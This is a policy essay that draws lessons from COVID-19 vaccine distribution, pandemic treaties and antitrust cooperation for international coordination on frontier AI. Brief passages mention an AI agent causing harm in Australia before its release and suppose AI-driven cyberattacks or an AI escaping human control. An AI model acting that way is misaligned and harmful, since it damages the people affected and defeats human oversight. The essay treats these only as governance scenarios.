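COVAX was an attempt to buy vaccines jointly for the whole world. WHO and three partners launched it in April 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX would order from several manufacturers to spread the risk that a vaccine failed, and would order in advance to give companies a reason to build factories early. Its first goal was to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about a fifth of the people in participating countries.

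COVAX delivered less than half of its original target for 2021. Press Herald's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022) put the total at roughly 910 million doses by 30 December 2021, a third of which had arrived in the last month. COVAX had already cut its target by 30%, to 1.425 billion doses, as Dental Tribune's *COVAX fails to deliver* reported, but it missed the lower target too. At the end of the year, about 70% of people in high-income countries had completed their first course of vaccination. In low-income countries the figure was about 4%, according to the American Academy.

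Gavi (2024), the vaccine alliance that bought doses for COVAX, judges the year more favorably. It counts 830 million doses delivered to the 92 poorer countries, only 13% short of a target of 950 million. But that target covered those countries alone and was less ambitious than COVAX's original goal.

By October 2023, COVAX had delivered 1.97 billion vaccine doses, including 1.76 billion to 87 poorer countries (Gavi's *COVAX update* (2023)). This was very close to its original goal, but nearly two years late. *Gavi commits USD 1.65 billion for COVID vaccines* (Usher, 2023) reported that demand was by then "close to zero" and that $2.7 billion of COVAX's money remained unspent.

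Gavi estimates that COVAX's doses had averted 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries by the end of 2022, about a fifth of the deaths that vaccines averted there. In the poorest countries, COVAX's doses accounted for three-quarters of the deaths averted, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths*. These figures come from a model and from an organisation assessing its own work, but a large benefit is plausible because many of these countries had hardly any other supply. People still died because doses arrived late. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that vaccines would have averted 45% more deaths in low-income countries in the first year of vaccination if each country had reached COVAX's 20% target.

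### Why the doses came late

Rich countries joined COVAX but could also buy vaccines elsewhere, and they had money available to do so. By mid-November 2020, before any regulator in the West had approved a vaccine, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses. Just over half were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's people. Canada had reserved enough to vaccinate its population several times over. COVAX was still raising funds, and manufacturers served their earlier customers first.

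Seth Berkley, Gavi's chief executive, told Michigan Public (2021) that COVAX could afford to work with only a few companies. The most important was the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. COVAX shipped doses to 100 countries in six weeks from late February 2021. Then a huge wave of infections hit India, and the government banned the institute from exporting its doses. COVAX lost 350 million doses it had been counting on. India did not lift the ban until October.

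Other governments restricted exports in less obvious ways. From late January 2021, the European Union required manufacturers to get permission to export vaccines, although it exempted deliveries to COVAX's poorer members. Italy used the rule in March to stop 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The United States had no formal ban, but its contracts put American orders first, and it used a wartime production law to give its own manufacturers priority for filters, bags and other supplies. In April the head of the Serum Institute publicly appealed to President Biden to allow exports of these supplies.

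Gavi's 2021 board paper *COVAX key strategic issues* blamed COVAX's shortfall in vaccine doses on export bans, technical delays and manufacturers that favoured other customers. Rich countries promised to make up some of the shortfall with donations. By 21 December 2021 they had delivered 378 million of the more than 1.5 billion doses they had pledged through 2022, according to Devex's *A year in COVID-19 vaccine inequity*.

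Money for giving the injections was late as well. The World Bank set aside $12 billion for vaccines, tests and treatments in October 2020, but by early June 2021 it had approved vaccine projects in only 25 countries. Gavi had planned to leave delivery to others, and created its own $775 million delivery fund that month. COVAX also made mistakes. *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2021) reports that officials in many of the countries it served said they could not find out when doses would come. Some shipments arrived so close to their expiry date that governments had to return them or throw them away.

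### Was it wrong to buy first?

Governments that bought vaccines for their own people also paid for factories that nobody else would have funded. A company normally waits for trial results before it builds a production line, because most vaccines fail. In 2020 the United States paid companies to build early and accepted that much of the money might be wasted. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine won authorisation. Castillo and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Science* that the capacity to vaccinate 3 billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per person vaccinated, while governments were paying between $6 and $40. If those estimates are right, the world invested too little, and governments that spent heavily on their own people helped to reduce the shortfall.

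Whether such spending hurts other countries depends on whether it adds capacity or only buys an earlier place in the queue. Suppose a factory makes 10 million doses a month and a rich country orders 60 million. If the country simply goes first, everyone else waits six months. If its money also pays for a second production line of the same size, the order takes three months, and the other countries then get 20 million doses a month. After six months they have received 60 million doses, as many as if the rich country had never ordered any, and from then on they are ahead.

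So the defence is good over a year or two but weak for the first few months, when most people had no immunity and vaccines were most valuable. It also doesn't justify buying and keeping far more doses than a country needed, or banning the export of doses that somebody else had paid for. India is harder to condemn, because its hospitals were running out of oxygen when it kept its vaccines at home, and hardly any government would have done otherwise.

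### Who gets the chips and the models?

Like the coronavirus genome, a trained AI model can be copied at almost no cost. But running it takes chips, which are scarce, as vaccine doses were. Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Other countries must rent computing power abroad or go without it.

The American government has changed its policy on sharing AI technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have let 18 allies buy advanced chips freely and capped sales to most other countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, and now promotes exports of American AI to friendly governments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments* supports working with "trusted partners" while denying access to adversaries. Under that approach, a country's access would depend more on its relations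 with Washington than on its needs. Vaccine donations followed a similar pattern in 2021. The American Academy found that they did not match where the most cases or people were, and attributed this to geopolitics.

AI companies also choose who gets access first. In 2026 Anthropic decided that an early version of its Mythos model was too good at hacking to release, and gave exclusive access to more than 40 companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Singh, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, objects that Google could secure its browser while smaller rivals had to wait. The eight recipients Singh names are all American. As with vaccines, there is a case for the choice of who goes first, because billions of people around the world use Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's software and are safer when it has fewer holes. A national health service or a bank that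 runs its own software benefits less from those fixes.

Advocates of AI restraint, including Scher and colleagues, offer access as part of what countries would get in return. But COVAX had contracts with the Serum Institute, and they were of little use once India had an emergency of its own. Anthropic's foreign customers similarly lost access to its best models overnight in June 2026. A government that gives up its own AI industry would be wise to ask for chips on its own soil, under the inspections that the draft already requires. WHO's members are still negotiating a comparable trade in the annex to the Pandemic Agreement, which would exchange samples of dangerous viruses for a share of the vaccines that companies make from them.

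### How rival companies got permission to cooperate

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or on how much to produce. In 2020 this worried drug companies that wanted to share information about their factories. They could ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan, but an answer usually took months. In their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19* of March 2020, the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. The department's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19* lists letters on protective equipment, blood plasma and medicines, and one on what to do with pigs that farmers could not sell.

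The most instructive letter went to six makers of antibody drugs, including Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and GSK. These drugs are made in large steel tanks that take months to set up for a particular product. A low estimate of demand for a COVID-19 antibody was 25 million doses. That was almost half of all the antibody doses sold in the United States in 2019, and more than any one company could make. The six companies wanted to tell one another what capacity and raw materials they had, so that whichever drug succeeded could go into production quickly.

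They wrote on 15 July 2020, and the Department of Justice (2020) approved the plan eight days later, with limits that the companies had proposed. The companies could not discuss prices or costs, decide together which customers to serve, or agree on whether anyone should build more capacity. They would continue to compete on research. The clearance lasted a year. The department approved the plan mainly because sharing this information would probably increase output. It acknowledged that competitors can use the same kind of information to restrict output and raise prices, and said it would be concerned if the six jointly moved capacity away from other drugs for that purpose.

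Since 2004, companies in the EU have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, but the European Commission made an exception for the pandemic. Intensive care units were running short of sedatives and muscle relaxants, and the Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) allowed manufacturers to decide jointly which factory should switch to which medicine. The letter came two days after a trade association of generic drug makers applied for it. Any manufacturer could join. The companies had to keep minutes, give the Commission copies of their agreements, and pass confidential figures through a third party that would release only totals. They could not discuss prices, and the arrangement would end once the risk of shortages had passed.

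### A promise not to hurry

On 8 September 2020, the heads of nine rival vaccine makers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly pledged to seek approval only after a large final-stage trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. Russia had approved a vaccine in August without waiting for such a trial, and many Americans feared that President Trump would force the approval of one before the election on 3 November. Pfizer announced its results on 9 November and applied for authorisation eleven days later.

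Nobody had to enforce the pledge. The US Food and Drug Administration was going to demand the trials anyway, and in October it also asked for about two months of safety data. A company that applied early would probably have got only bad publicity, whereas all nine gained if people trusted the vaccines. The pledge also let each company work as fast as it could until it applied.

An AI version of the vaccine pledge could be a promise not to release a model until outside testers have found it safe enough. This would be useful, but less so than the vaccine pledge was. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before release, so a company that broke the promise could start selling the model immediately. Researchers also haven't agreed on which test results would count as safe. And unlike an unused vaccine, an AI model can do harm before it is released, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia.

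### The antitrust dispute of 2026

In a September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace of AI development, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption to begin. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies six days after the essay. The plaintiffs say that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed a slowdown on the same day, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for regulation.

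To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement. Merely copying one another doesn't count as one, and the speed of the replies is as consistent with copying as with conspiracy. The case still shows why company lawyers are nervous, since a few social media posts were enough to bring it.

The proposed antitrust exemption for AI companies has met resistance in Washington. Some senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). According to the headline of another Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*,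 the administration thinks the leading companies want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and offered a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down should get special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies, and several suggested business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries restricting competition in the name of safety. The panel was small and hand-picked, and the Chamber is a business lobby, but the experts' answers match Singh's recommendation, which uses the pandemic letters as a model.

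### Would the pandemic reviews cover a slowdown?

They would cover some of what the companies want to do. Laboratories that shared information about dangerous behaviour in their models, or ways to test for it, would be exchanging technical knowledge for a limited purpose, much as the antibody makers did. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that antitrust policy can allow joint testing and shared information without giving up its principles. But the 2020 letters relied on official guidelines for collaboration between competitors, and the Biden administration withdrew those guidelines at the end of its term. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

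Antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down differently. The department cleared the antibody makers because they planned to produce more, and in the March 2020 statement the agencies warned that they would still pursue competitors who agreed to produce less. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a formal pause could fall into that category.

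Even if a court does weigh the benefits, it may not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering was dangerous. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the purpose of antitrust law. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient if the danger were a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that, because a winning plaintiff can collect three times the damages.

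The form of the pause matters a great deal. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies other developers. They then stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

| How the laboratories come to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
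| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still holds back its rivals |
| They sign an agreement with one another | High |
| A law orders all of them to pause | Largely none |

The commitments, checks and penalties for cheating that make a pause more likely to hold are also the best evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement. A review letter would help companies learn what the Justice Department intends, but it would not bind state attorneys general or stop subscribers from suing.

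A law would remove most of the problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with anybody. Companies may also lobby for such a law together, as the agencies reminded them in March 2020. Governments that wanted an international slowdown could each order their own companies to comply, as they did in the lockdowns. All the restaurants in a city stopped serving at once because they were ordered to. If the owners had arranged this among themselves, it would have been a flagrant restriction of output.

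## Did the crisis produce lasting international rules?

A government can order all its own companies to stop at once, but it needs an agreement to bind other governments. The pandemic gave states a strong reason to write better agreements. In March 2021, leaders from every region backed a treaty that would legally bind countries to prepare for pandemics together, according to the Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026). By December 2026, states had amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) and adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, though no country could sign it yet.

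### The amended health regulations

WHO's members adopted the IHR amendments on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The best-known change is a second, higher alarm. WHO's director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a term that the Pandemic Agreement also uses and that WHO (2025) defines in its text. An international health emergency qualifies if a communicable disease causes it and four conditions hold:

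- The disease has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, coordinated international action across governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria for a pandemic emergency, so the WHO director-general can declare one before hospitals are full. In 2020 this definition would have given legal meaning to the word "pandemic", which many governments were waiting to hear. But the declaration doesn't oblige any state to close schools or borders, and governments could ignore it as they ignored the emergency the WHO declared in January 2020.

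The amendments also require each government to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules, and they set up a committee of member states to help with implementation. The text describes the committee's work as "non-punitive". States chose not to add penalties even though they had just lived through widespread breaches of the IHR. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) nevertheless calls the improvements significant, because they strengthened outbreak detection and improved access to money and medical supplies.

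Like the 2005 rules, the amendments bound every state that did not reject them in time. Most governments therefore became bound by doing nothing, but the design also makes opting out easy. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty over health policy. Italy and a few other states also rejected them. States that reject the amendments remain under the older version, although the American position is less clear because the United States has also left WHO.

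President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The order cited WHO's handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform, the political influence of its members and the size of American contributions. The pandemic had already exposed WHO's weakness, and anger over the pandemic helped weaken it further by contributing to the loss of its largest donor. WHO's members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

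### A treaty that nobody can sign

WHO's assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote demanded by Slovakia the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained (Particle.news, *WHO Member States Approve Landmark Global Pandemic Agreement*). The United States took no part.

The agreement covers disease surveillance, health systems, research, manufacturing and much else. Most of its duties use the word "shall" but leave each government so much discretion that it could plausibly claim to comply while doing very little. For example, a state must strengthen its surveillance, but only "subject to the availability of resources" and in light of its national circumstances. It must also take measures to protect human, animal and environmental health together, but only those "that it considers appropriate".

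A few duties are firmer. Each state must monitor its own preparedness, and it must have a policy on attaching conditions to public research grants so that poorer countries get timely access to the resulting products. These conditions could include affordable prices or licences for manufacturers in developing countries. They might have made a difference in 2020, when governments paid for much of the vaccine effort. But the agreement lets each government choose which conditions to impose.

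The last dispute was over technology transfer, the sharing of manufacturing know-how. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that negotiators worked for more than 24 hours on the final day, divided between those who wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary and those who wanted stronger obligations. The adopted text qualifies transfer with the phrase "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". The Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* attributes this wording to rich countries protecting their industries. It also notes that states kept their existing right under trade law to use compulsory measures if voluntary talks fail.

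The agreement gives WHO no new power over governments. Gript, an Irish news site, quotes WHO's assurance that nothing in the draft would let it order states to admit or ban travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns. Some opponents of the treaty had feared that WHO would gain these powers.

Wilkinson and colleagues criticize the agreement, writing that its guidance on fair access to vaccines and on lasting finance is either missing or non-binding. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the talks, defends the compromise in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). She thinks a less ambitious text is better than none because states can build on it later. This worked for the ozone convention of 1985, which set no limits on any chemical but led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. But the climate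 convention of 1992 also began with vague duties, and global emissions kept rising for decades.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Whom they bind | Penalty for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHR of 2005 | In force since 2007 | Parties that rejected the 2024 amendments | None |
| IHR as amended in 2024 | In force since September 2025 | All other parties | None |
| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted, not yet open for signature | Nobody | Not applicable yet |
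| Annex on pathogens and benefits | Under negotiation, due in May 2027 | Nobody | Not applicable yet |

The resolution that adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement urges states to follow it voluntarily if a pandemic emergency occurs before it takes effect. If one began tomorrow, the amendments to the International Health Regulations would be the only binding international rules made since COVID-19.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

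States cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they adopt its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return, companies that use them would share what they make. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them. At least half of that share would be free, and the rest would be affordably priced.

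This could be a large improvement on COVAX. Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, so a fifth would have been about 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX had delivered by the end of that year. WHO would also receive its share from the first batches instead of waiting behind earlier customers. However, WHO would get the full fifth only if every manufacturer took part, and a company's promise wouldn't by itself stop its government from blocking exports, as India did in 2021.

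The trade is hard to agree on because a country that publishes a sequence cannot take it back, while the vaccines arrive months later, if at all. In 2007, Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later, WHO's members agreed on a system for pandemic influenza in which manufacturers sign contracts promising vaccines or other benefits. The annex would extend a similar bargain to other dangerous pathogens.

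Developing countries therefore want binding contracts before anyone gets access. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a paper for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, reports that more than 80 states had submitted draft standard contracts by December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries objected that imposing full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies, and encourage users to get their data elsewhere.

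COVID-19 provides evidence both for and against relying on goodwill. Zhang's team published the virus's genome without a contract, and days spent negotiating terms could have led to many deaths. But poorer countries then waited far longer than rich ones for vaccines, so their governments have little reason to rely on goodwill next time.

By July 2026, the Africa Group and the EU had proposed competing models. Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, countries or regions would keep control of samples and raw data, and manufacturers would have to accept the provider's terms for data access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with several routes to access. Buder explains that both would use a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, legally binding contracts, and permanent identifiers linking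 each sequence to its original sample. They differ mainly in who holds the data and when a user's obligations begin. Binding terms need not always cause long delays, because a researcher could accept them electronically in minutes before downloading a sequence.

The talks have also reopened the old conflict over reporting outbreaks. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes a proposal to require countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU reportedly fears that a country might find such a pathogen and stay silent because nobody is ill yet. Other countries want to assess the risk first, arguing that a virus found in remote wildlife may pose no immediate danger. Some rich countries want access to pathogens that could cause smaller emergencies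 but are unwilling to share products during those emergencies. One developing-country delegate said that without access contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share.

The Pandemic Agreement's annex was due in May 2026, but on 22 May WHO's assembly gave negotiators another year. At the opening of the November round, Algeria, speaking for African states, insisted that access and benefits stand "on an equal footing" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After two weeks of talks, Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the negotiations, reported considerable progress on both (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the new target of May 2027.

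Even if states meet that target, the treaty will not take effect until 60 of them have ratified it, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months after adoption to take effect. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029 at the earliest, about nine years after the pandemic began. Amprou worries that long talks also lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start.

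An AI treaty that offered access to chips or models in return for restraint would have the same timing problem. A country that closed its frontier laboratories would lose its research teams quickly but receive the promised access year by year. Its government would want the contracts first, as the Africa Group does.

### Will binding AI rules have to wait for a disaster?

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that binding international limits on frontier AI were close to impossible under existing conditions. The United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Many other countries care more about getting the technology than about limiting it. A crisis could change these calculations by making inaction worse for governments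 than coordination. It could also weaken the people who normally block agreements, and it could let a few officials decide quickly.

The paper compares three crises: the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. The financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and to Basel III, which sets standards for how much capital banks must hold. WannaCry was malicious software that locked users' files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of England's health service trusts. A researcher halted it that evening by registering an internet address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally.

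| Condition for success | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harm | Banks failed in all major economies | Victims were random and in many countries | Every country suffered, but governments blamed one another |
| Existing institutions | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | A new British cyber centre, with no international equivalent | WHO, already weakened |
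| Agreed facts | Experts understood how the panic spread | A known software flaw with an available fix | The virus's origin and expert advice were in dispute |
| Concentrated authority | Officials had emergency powers | Technical experts led | Each government managed its own response |

The comparison is useful for planning, but it is weak evidence that international rules usually need a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the three cases to illustrate different kinds of response, and all three were crises. Testing the claim would also require looking at rules that states made without one. Wilkinson and colleagues mention an example, the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, in which states agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A draft had been ready for years, and states reached agreement when political interests aligned, not after a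 sudden disaster. States also banned biological weapons in 1972 without first suffering a biological war, although that treaty had no inspections.

The successes are also more modest than the table suggests. Basel III is not a treaty, so it has no legal force until countries write it into their own laws, and several have delayed its final parts. Cybersecurity experts told Wilkinson and colleagues that WannaCry had helped to clarify that states should not attack critical services such as hospitals. But UN experts had already drafted such norms by 2015, and NotPetya, an even more destructive attack that Western governments attributed to the Russian military, followed only weeks after WannaCry, so the norm is weak evidence that the crisis produced good rules.

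The nuclear accident at Chernobyl, which the paper also cites, fits its argument better. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them. Both required relatively little of governments. If AI follows that pattern, a disaster might quickly lead governments to accept a duty to report incidents, but limits on development would remain as hard to agree on as the annex.

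Other crises have produced few lasting rules. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that climate change has led only to commitments that fall far short of what the problem requires. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people, the main new check on countries' readiness was a voluntary evaluation. COVID-19 is the hardest case for the view that disasters lead to good rules, because few shocks could be larger without destroying the governments that would have to respond.

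Some AI disasters would meet the four conditions better than others. A financial crash that AI agents caused in several countries would hurt all the major powers, and central banks would already have authority to act. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, governments could again dispute its origin. After a cyberattack by an AI system, the best evidence might be in one company's records, as it was after the Medicare breach. If an AI system escaped human control altogether, governments might have no chance to write rules afterwards.

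A crisis can also produce binding rules too quickly. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. The United States and China both voted for the resolution, which shows that states can create worldwide duties within weeks when the great powers agree. But the resolution did not define terrorism, and some governments later used their new laws against peaceful opponents. A hurried ban on "dangerous AI" could be misused in the same way if it left that term undefined.

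Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements before a crisis. The scope, main duties and technical language would be settled early, and the draft would be divided into parts that states can combine to suit the crisis. Existing bodies should be ready to carry out the agreement. They cite the rules for large banks as an example of a trigger set in advance. When a bank's score for size and importance passes a threshold, it automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Under an AI agreement, a specified kind of incident could trigger outside inspection of models like the one involved. Governments would have to define the incident before they knew which country's company would cause it, which should make a fair definition easier.

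Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest leaving difficult questions of enforcement and burden-sharing for a later approval phase. The Pandemic Agreement shows the risk of postponing them. Negotiators finished most of its text in 2025 by moving the hardest question about sharing into an annex, which has held up the entire treaty since. Wilkinson and colleagues could plausibly answer that a new crisis would break such a deadlock. But if the draft omits who pays and who can inspect, governments would still have to negotiate the most divisive clauses during the emergency.

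### A treaty for everyone or a small coalition?

The Pandemic Agreement is so vague partly because it had to satisfy well over a hundred governments. A smaller group can leave out the least willing and agree on more. Such a group can work when outsiders cannot do its members much harm. In April 2021, Australia and New Zealand began allowing quarantine-free travel between them while keeping their borders closed to most others, which did not require the rest of the world's consent. New Zealand suspended the arrangement in July when Australian outbreaks grew.

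Welsh's account of the G7 gives less reason for confidence in small groups, since the G7 could not even agree on a joint statement in March 2020. Welsh also describes a conflict over who pays and who benefits, which a small group may settle among its own members but make worse for everyone else. Large negotiations at least include weaker countries and give them a chance to work together. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, said on a podcast covered by Health Policy Watch that some delegations to the pandemic talks had 20 to 25 experts, while African delegations often had only one or two. By working together, 47 African countries gained a common voice.

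For AI, small groups have so far mostly produced declarations. Finland and Norway issued a joint call in September 2026, although neither has a leading AI developer. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

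Having companies sign directly is useful because they hold the information about incidents. But although these sixteen signatories had volunteered and did not have to accommodate an unwilling government, they produced wording almost as cautious as the Pandemic Agreement's. Keeping a group small removes some vetoes, but it does not make the remaining members willing to accept strict limits.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a far stronger coalition, led by the United States and China, to carry out its draft agreement to halt AI development. *The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares this to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or Britain and the United States with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. The essay argues that if superintelligent AI is at least as dangerous as those enemies, the two powers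 should put their rivalry aside. It adds that countries accept enormous costs in such emergencies. US spending on the Second World War peaked at more than 40% of annual economic output.

The examples are all alliances that formed, so they do not show how often rivals fail to unite. They also suggest that the danger may have to strike first. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until Germany invaded it in June 1941, and Churchill sided with the Soviets only then. COVID-19 threatened both the United States and China, yet in 2020 their governments spent much of their energy blaming each other for it. The institute could reply that the virus never threatened either state's survival. But both states hope to gain from more powerful AI, and neither could have hoped to gain by helping the virus spread.

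Wartime coalitions also tend to end with the war, but a halt to AI might have to last for decades. The essay accepts that its analogy is imperfect, since people could object that the threat from AI is not clear, external or defeatable. It argues that the danger will become clearer with time, hopefully soon enough for governments to act. This is close to the Chatham House position, although the essay calls for a much more drastic response.

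A small agreement can also grow into a universal one. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, but its trade restrictions and its fund gave others reasons to join, and every UN member eventually did. However, its first signatories included the United States, then the largest producer of the chemicals it restricted, while the Paris Call began without either of the two countries that lead in AI.

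## Is AI easier or harder to control than a virus?

Nearly all the companies that can train a frontier model are in the United States or China, which is why those two countries matter so much to any AI agreement. The pandemic was not concentrated in this way, so every government had to deal with it at home. AI looks much easier to control than a virus in this respect, but harder in several others.

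### Few companies, but each one counts

Restraining frontier AI mainly requires changing what a few companies do, whereas during the pandemic governments had to change how billions of people worked, travelled and met. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Some of these figures are rough. Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips.

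Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use, so a government could reach them through the companies they rent from. The chipmaker TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Carlsmith thinks this supply chain would give governments a lot of leverage if they wanted to use it.

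The small number of AI companies helps less than one might expect, because a halt to AI development could fail if even one capable developer ignored it. A lockdown can work despite many violations, since an epidemic shrinks as long as each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Compliance of 95% would have been very good for a lockdown in 2020. But if each of five AI developers independently had a 95% chance of complying with a halt, there would be only a 77% chance that all five complied. With twenty developers, the chance would fall to 36%.

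### How long will the group stay small?

How long the group stays small depends largely on how fast algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months (range 5 to 14). Scher and colleagues use a similar estimate. At the 8-month rate, if the leading developers paused, a rogue project with a tenth of their compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the fast end of the range, those times would be 17 months and just under three years. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, since fewer people and chips would be devoted to it, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

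Recent models show how much less compute is now needed to reach a given level of capability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scores 146 and took only about a fifth as much compute to train. Some of that gain may come from training on the answers of stronger models. If so, a developer that is behind can catch up with relatively little compute but might need more to take the lead.

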